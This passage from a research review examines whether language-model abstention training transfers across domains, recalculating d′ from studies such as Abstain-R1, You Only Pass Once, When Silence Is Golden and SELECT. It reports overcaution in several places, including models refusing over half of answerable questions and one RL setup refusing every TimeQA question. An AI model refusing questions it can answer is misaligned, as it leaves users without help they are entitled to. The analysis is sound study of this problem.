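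*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found a still larger effect from one line of the prompt. The prompt told 12 versions of small open models to abstain if they were less than 75 percent likely to be right. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the mean abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent on the same questions. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 percent made almost no difference. A comparison between domains therefore needs the same instructions, answer options and reply format in both, because a change in wording could outweigh any change in judgment.

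Total refusal rates can also hide changes on individual questions. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 900 questions that could not be answered from their images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an irrelevant instruction to refuse unsafe requests lowered the refusal rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but 6.3 percent of responses changed from answers to refusals and 7.9 percent changed from refusals to answers.

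An instruction to refuse when the image provided too little evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points, depending on the model and on whether the instruction came before or after the question. Supervised fine-tuning had a larger effect, raising the smallest model's refusals from 14 to 88 percent without any added instruction. None of the fine-tuned models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, which Suresh and colleagues treat as a check for indiscriminate refusal. The check rules out refusal of everything, but because any image can be described, it doesn't show whether the models would refuse specific questions that the image does answer. Those questions correspond to unfamiliar-looking questions whose answers a model knows.

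### Difficulty and confidence in a regression

Regression can control for difficulty without sorting questions into bands. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option versions of SimpleQA questions. The paper measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs, with the options in a different order each time. When the model could abstain, its confidence in its earlier forced answer predicted abstention much better than difficulty did. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Once the regression included confidence, difficulty added little to the prediction (p = 0.053).

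This is good evidence that GPT-4o's abstentions follow its confidence, but it doesn't show that the model abstains on the right questions. It abstained on 56.6 percent of them, yet its accuracy rose only from 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question to 69.1 percent on those it chose to answer. If the option to abstain didn't change its other answers, it refused 53 percent of the questions it would have answered correctly and 63 percent of those it would have gotten wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.3.

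A further experiment changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly by altering its internal activations while it answered the same 500 questions. Abstention fell from 66.5 percent at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0 percent at the highest, while accuracy on answered questions fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. A model that becomes less confident about every unfamiliar subject could likewise refuse far more often with little gain in accuracy on the questions it answers.

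All the questions came from one dataset, so the study doesn't test transfer. An evaluator could adapt the regression by predicting refusals from each question's success rate, its domain and the interaction of the two. If the refusal rate were higher in the new domain at every success rate, that would suggest a general increase in caution. A weaker relation between success rate and refusal in the new domain would suggest that the model is worse at separating questions it can answer from those it can't.

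This regression should leave out the model's confidence. If an unfamiliar subject lowers a model's confidence on questions it can answer correctly, that drop causes the false refusals. Comparing only questions with equal confidence would hide the failure that the test is meant to find.

### Limits of matching

Questions with the same success rate can be difficult in different ways. A model might give a different wrong number each time it is asked for the population of an obscure village, but repeat the same wrong answer each time it is asked about a popular misconception. Both questions have a success rate of zero, but the first gives the model much stronger evidence that its answer may be wrong. If the training domain contains mainly obscure facts and the held-out domain mainly misconceptions, correct refusals will probably be less frequent in the held-out domain, even if the two sets' success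 rates match perfectly.

An evaluator can report how varied the wrong answers are in each band instead of also matching the questions on that variety. The variety may reflect the same doubt that the model should use when deciding whether to refuse, so matching on it would remove part of what the test measures.

Matching can also discard the questions most typical of a domain. In the invented example with three bands, drawing equal numbers would leave 200 questions per band, removing two-thirds of the training domain's easiest questions and three-fifths of the held-out domain's hardest. The remaining held-out questions would be unusually easy for their subject, perhaps because they concern famous facts, and the model might behave differently on them than on the questions users normally ask. Evaluators should therefore report the unmatched results as well.

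Drawing or weighting questions helps only where the two domains overlap in difficulty. If a model gets almost nothing right in the held-out domain, the test has no well-known questions to compare, and no calculation can show whether the model would have refused such questions.

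## What cross-domain studies show when both kinds of error are counted

The main cross-domain studies compare whole test sets rather than questions matched for difficulty, but several publish enough data to calculate both refusal rates. Their results fall into three groups. In the first, the model still separates the questions it should refuse from the rest. In the second, it separates them but refuses far too many or far too few. In the third, the published numbers could reflect either real transfer or blanket refusal.

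Most of these studies test models on unanswerable questions, often made by deleting the correct option or the relevant text. They count any refusal of an answerable question as a false refusal. The d′ values below were recalculated and, unless noted, measure how well a model separates unanswerable from answerable questions.

### General-purpose models on AbstentionBench questions

*AbstentionBench* contains both answerable and unanswerable questions and found that widely used models often fail to abstain when they should. *Abstain-R1* tests models on Abstain-Test, which has 2,900 questions drawn from 12 AbstentionBench datasets and a set of math problems. It also tests the same models on Abstain-QA, which combines questions on Carnatic music, MMLU questions and PopQA questions about entities. Each table cell gives the share of unanswerable questions refused, then the share of answerable questions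 refused.

| Model | Abstain-Test | d′ | Abstain-QA | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% / 9% | 1.0 | 10% / 1% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% / 12% | 1.4 | 35% / 9% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% / 11% | 1.4 | 31% / 4% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% / 9% | 1.4 | 9% / 0.2% | 1.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 refused 52 percent of the unanswerable questions on one test and 9 percent on a second, yet it distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well on both (d′ for the second test is imprecise because the model refused almost no answerable questions). Someone who saw only the refusals of unanswerable questions would conclude that the model was much worse at telling the two apart on the second test. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

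### Discrimination kept

The *Abstain-R1* model was first fine-tuned on 4,600 worked examples, most of them from the same datasets as Abstain-Test, and then trained with reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30 percent of them unanswerable. Its training included no Abstain-QA questions. Figures before each arrow are for the starting model.

| Test | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | d′ |
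|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test (sources used in training) | 9% → 68% | 19% → 20% | −0.4 → 1.3 |
| PopQA | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| MMLU | 15% → 15% | 5% → 3% | 0.6 → 0.9 |
| Carnatic music | 40% → 46% | 35% → 39% | 0.1 → 0.2 |

The best evidence of transfer here comes from PopQA, where correct refusals rose by 25 percentage points and false refusals by 3. A lower refusal threshold alone would not produce this result. On MMLU, discrimination seems to have improved slightly although the model refused no more often, so counting refusals would not have shown the improvement. Both gains are much smaller than the gain on familiar sources.

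The music results, which the paper presents as a sign of transfer, are much weaker evidence. False refusals rose almost as much as correct ones, and the model could barely distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions before or after training. Some of the false refusals may have been sensible, since the model answered only 20 percent of the answerable music questions correctly. Forcing the model to answer the questions it refused would show how many it knew.

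A score read from a model's activations can transfer better than refusal behavior trained into the model. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of judging whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They used four human-labeled datasets (SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue), and half of the questions in each test set were unanswerable.

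The simplest method trains nothing. It averages the model's activations over answerable examples, does the same for unanswerable ones, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. The position of a new question's activations along that direction is its score. The researchers compared this with two trained judges. One was a small network that edits the activations, and the other was LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. These are the shares of correct judgments for Qwen2.5-7B:

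| Method | Same dataset | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

For the fixed direction, the researchers set the cutoff at the median score on each new dataset, so the method refuses about half of the questions. Because half are unanswerable, its two kinds of error must be about equally common. An accuracy of 80.2 percent thus means it refused about 80 percent of the unanswerable questions and 20 percent of the answerable ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.7, compared with 1.9 on the original dataset, so the method discriminated nearly as well on the new data.

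A median cutoff refuses half of the questions, so it depends on knowing that half are unanswerable. If only 10 percent were, it would refuse at least 44 percent of the answerable ones.

The result also depends on the size of the model. In a wider comparison of five datasets, the direction's average AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.94 on the dataset it was derived from to 0.88 on the others. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.92 to 0.74, and two of the 20 pairings of source and test datasets scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance.

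### Discrimination kept, threshold misplaced

Luo and colleagues also trained the editing network to choose between two answers and "cannot answer". They trained one version on MuSiQue, then tested it on αNLI, which asks for the likelier explanation of two observations, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the likelier continuation of a scene. They made unanswerable versions by replacing the relevant text with unrelated text.

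The 7-billion-parameter version wrongly refused 10 percent of answerable questions on MuSiQue, 27 percent on HellaSwag and 26 percent on αNLI. The probability it gave to "cannot answer" still separated unanswerable from answerable questions well, with AUROCs of at least 0.92. The researchers replaced the model's decision rule with a cutoff that refused the quarter of each test set with the highest "cannot answer" probabilities, matching the true share of unanswerable questions. The share of fully correct responses rose from 68.2 to 74.4 percent on HellaSwag and from 73.3 to 81.0 percent on αNLI. The AUROCs support the researchers' conclusion that most of the failure to transfer lay in the decision rule.

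Training on a mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue, with the same total number of examples, cut false refusals to 9.9 percent on HellaSwag and 4.7 percent on αNLI. Only the HellaSwag figure concerns transfer, because the training now included αNLI. The improvement on HellaSwag may come from its similarity to αNLI rather than from more varied training data, since the researchers built both tests in the same way. The false refusal rate on HellaSwag after training on αNLI alone would help separate these explanations.

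The mixture also gave 74.4 percent correct responses on HellaSwag, the same as the MuSiQue-only version with a new cutoff, so the second source seems to have corrected the threshold without improving the model's judgment. Abstention had transferred, but the training had no advantage over a prompt, since the untrained model gave 78.4 percent correct responses when asked directly, with the same kind of cutoff applied.

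Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) concluded, more pessimistically, in *When Silence Is Golden* that abstention is hard to generalize. They trained Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, a set of date-dependent questions, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The model receives an article and should reply "No Answer" if the article doesn't answer the question. They then tested the models on HellaSwag and MMLU, after removing the correct option from 12 percent of the questions, and on SQuAD 2.0, where about half of the questions are unanswerable.

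They report counts of correct and false abstentions, which can be converted into rates. Each cell gives the share of unanswerable questions refused, the share of answerable questions refused, and d′. The fine-tuned models were trained on the easier version of TimeQA.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 15% / 15%, 0.0 | 8% / 6%, 0.1 | 83% / 71%, 0.4 |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned | 18% / 9%, 0.4 | 12% / 8%, 0.2 | 69% / 45%, 0.6 |
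| 7B, untrained | 3% / 3%, 0.1 | 7% / 3%, 0.4 | 13% / 1%, 1.1 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 14% / 8%, 0.3 | 17% / 5%, 0.7 | 69% / 22%, 1.3 |

After this training, the smaller model made fewer correct refusals on SQuAD 2.0, although Zhou and colleagues describe the gain in correct refusals as consistent. Its discrimination still improved because its false refusals fell even more. For the larger model on the same dataset, correct refusals rose more than fivefold, but d′ rose only from 1.1 to 1.3, a difference that could be chance. Here the training mostly corrected a threshold for refusing that had been too high. That was useful, since the share of right decisions about whether to answer rose from 55 to 73 percent.

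Reinforcement learning moved the threshold the other way, toward answering. On TimeQA itself, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused 38 percent of unanswerable questions and 9 percent of answerable ones, which gives a d′ of 1.0. On HellaSwag and MMLU together, a model trained this way refused only 15 of 4,000 questions. The researchers call this overconfidence, which is accurate from a user's point of view because the model answered 467 of the 480 unanswerable questions.

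But 13 of those 15 refusals were correct, when random refusals would have produced about two. The model had kept some ability to recognize unanswerable questions, but it almost never refused to answer them. After training on the harder version of TimeQA, only 3 of 19 refusals were correct, about what chance would give. The probability that each model assigned to "No Answer" on every question would show how well it distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones, even when that probability was too low to produce a refusal.

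The mix of training questions can shift a model's threshold for refusing so far that it answers nothing. When the researchers raised the share of unanswerable questions in the reinforcement learning data from 12.4 to 50 percent, the model refused every question in the TimeQA test. This was correct for all 322 unanswerable questions and wrong for all 2,544 answerable ones.

The reward has a similar effect. The *Abstain-R1* model lost a point in training whenever it refused an answerable question. A version trained without that penalty refused 82 percent of unanswerable and 36 percent of answerable questions on Abstain-Test, compared with 68 and 20 percent for the final model. Both versions have a d′ of 1.3.

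R-Tuning's ParaRel results only partly fit this group, because on new domains its models refused many more known questions and distinguished known from unknown questions less well.

### Evidence too thin to tell

Luo and colleagues conclude in *You Only Pass Once* that the judgment transfers across datasets only as a fixed direction. But they gave the direction a new cutoff for each dataset, while the two trained judges, the editing network and LoRA, kept the decision rule they had learned in training. Some of the trained judges' 16- and 22-point drops could therefore come from a misplaced threshold, as happened when the editing network learned to abstain. AUROCs for both judges on the new datasets would settle this.

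*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong generalization for GeoDe, a method that tries to remove misleading examples from abstention training. A simple classifier uses the model's activations to predict whether the model can answer each question. GeoDe keeps only the quarter of questions on which the classifier is most certain, then trains the model to answer or refuse them accordingly. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and the out-of-domain tests were Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

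Unlike most studies in this area, this one concerns answerable questions that the model gets wrong. It reports two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, one for answering known questions and one for refusing unknown ones. A model that refuses everything gets a refusal F1 of

2 × (1 − base accuracy) ÷ (2 − base accuracy)

If a model knows 5 percent of SimpleQA, it would get a refusal score of 97 percent by refusing every question. Llama-3-8B scored 96.1 percent on SimpleQA with R-Tuning and 94.8 percent with one version of GeoDe, so the refusal score is almost uninformative on such a hard set.

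The two F1 scores together say more. Suppose the tuned model still gets every known question right when it answers. Then the share of all questions that are both known and answered is

answer F1 × (1 − refusal F1) ÷ (2 − answer F1 − refusal F1)

For R-Tuning on Natural Questions, this gives 0.470 × 0.219 ÷ 0.749 = 13.7 percent. Adding the base accuracy gives both refusal rates. The CRaFT experiments measured 66.8 percent for this model on TriviaQA and 40.3 percent on Natural Questions, though with a different prompt and grader. With those values, the estimates are:

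| Method | TriviaQA: unknown / known refused | d′ | Natural Questions: unknown / known refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 96% / 36% | 2.1 | 93% / 66% | 1.0 |
| GeoDe | 93% / 30% | 2.0 | 89% / 57% | 1.1 |

By these estimates, both methods kept some discrimination on Natural Questions but refused more than half of the questions the model could answer correctly. GeoDe's higher combined score there would come mostly from refusing less, not from better discrimination. But the estimates are sensitive to the assumed base accuracy. Assuming 65 percent on TriviaQA would lower both d′ values there to about 1.8, and assuming 35 percent on Natural Questions would lower them to 0.8 for R-Tuning and 0.9 for GeoDe. The five counts that An and colleagues used to calculate the F1 scores would give exact rates instead of estimates.

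Tests on SelfAware are even less conclusive because they omit refusal rates on the dataset's answerable questions, as R-Tuning's original tests did. The *Abstain-R1* model refused 91 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 82 percent before training. Llama-3-8B refused 98 percent with R-Tuning and 99 percent with GeoDe.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B on trivia, math problems (a quarter of them unanswerable), and questions that need long answers. For short answers, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeds 10 percent. The training did not include SimpleQA. In these results, the refused share is what remains after subtracting correct and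 wrong answers, so it may include unreadable replies.

| SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Refused | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 0.7% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 12.3% |
| MiMo-7B, before | 1.9% | 51.1% | 47.0% | 3.6% |
| MiMo-7B, after | 1.9% | 12.4% | 85.7% | 13.3% |

If the trained models had refused at random, they would have needed to get 12 or 13 percent of SimpleQA right when forced to answer. Before training, their accuracy on the questions they chose to answer was less than a third of that, so some discrimination probably carried over. But the training also changed the answers considerably. Qwen3-4B's overall accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 34 to 41 percent even though it now refused 40 percent of the questions. Forcing the trained models to answer every question would show how much of the gain on SimpleQA came from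 better refusals, and how many correct answers Qwen3-4B withheld.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that caution learned on short questions carries over to long answers. On FactScore, a test of long factual answers, Qwen3-4B came to refuse about 30 percent of the questions and MiMo-7B about 20 percent. But the scoring counts a refusal as fully correct. MiMo-7B's accuracy rose from 1 to 21 percent, so refusals could account for nearly all of the increase. Qwen3-4B's rose from 5 to 44 percent. Subtracting its refusals leaves about 14 points, which is an accuracy of about 20 percent on the questions it answered. Its answers probably became more reliable, but we can't tell whether it refused the questions it would have answered wrongly without forcing it to answer them.

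CRaFT's comparison on Natural Questions is unresolved for the same reason, because the forced accuracy of the refusal-tuned model is unknown.

### Refusing a topic

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) studies how refusal spreads when developers want a model to avoid a topic. Its benchmark, SELECT, makes models refuse harmless subjects they can discuss well, such as rivers, rather than questions they can't answer.

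SELECT arranges 394 concepts in a hierarchy, along with 156 combinations of concepts. A model told to avoid rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, and its generalization is the share of such questions it refuses. It should still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general, and its specificity is the share of these it doesn't refuse. Generalization corresponds to the correct refusal rate, and specificity corresponds to one minus the false refusal rate.

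Across six models, most techniques produced refusal rates above 80 percent on the chosen concept, but the rates were 19 percent lower on average for narrower concepts within it. The drop was 21 to 26 percent for prompting and for steering the model's activations, and 7 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had an advantage in this comparison because its training data included questions about the narrower concepts.

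Models also refused questions they should have answered. Specificity was lower for concepts further down the hierarchy, so a model told to avoid a narrow concept was more likely to refuse questions about neighbouring ones. Part of this may be measurement error, since the phrase-matching program that detected refusals had a false-positive rate of 8.8 percent. Vasisht and colleagues found no technique that was best on every measure.

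A model could score perfectly on SELECT without being able to tell which questions it can answer correctly. The benchmark is still relevant to abstention training, because a model that often fails on one subject may learn to refuse all questions on that subject and related ones. An evaluator could use SELECT's hierarchy to check this by training a model to abstain on a subject it often gets wrong, then measuring refusals on related subjects it usually gets right.
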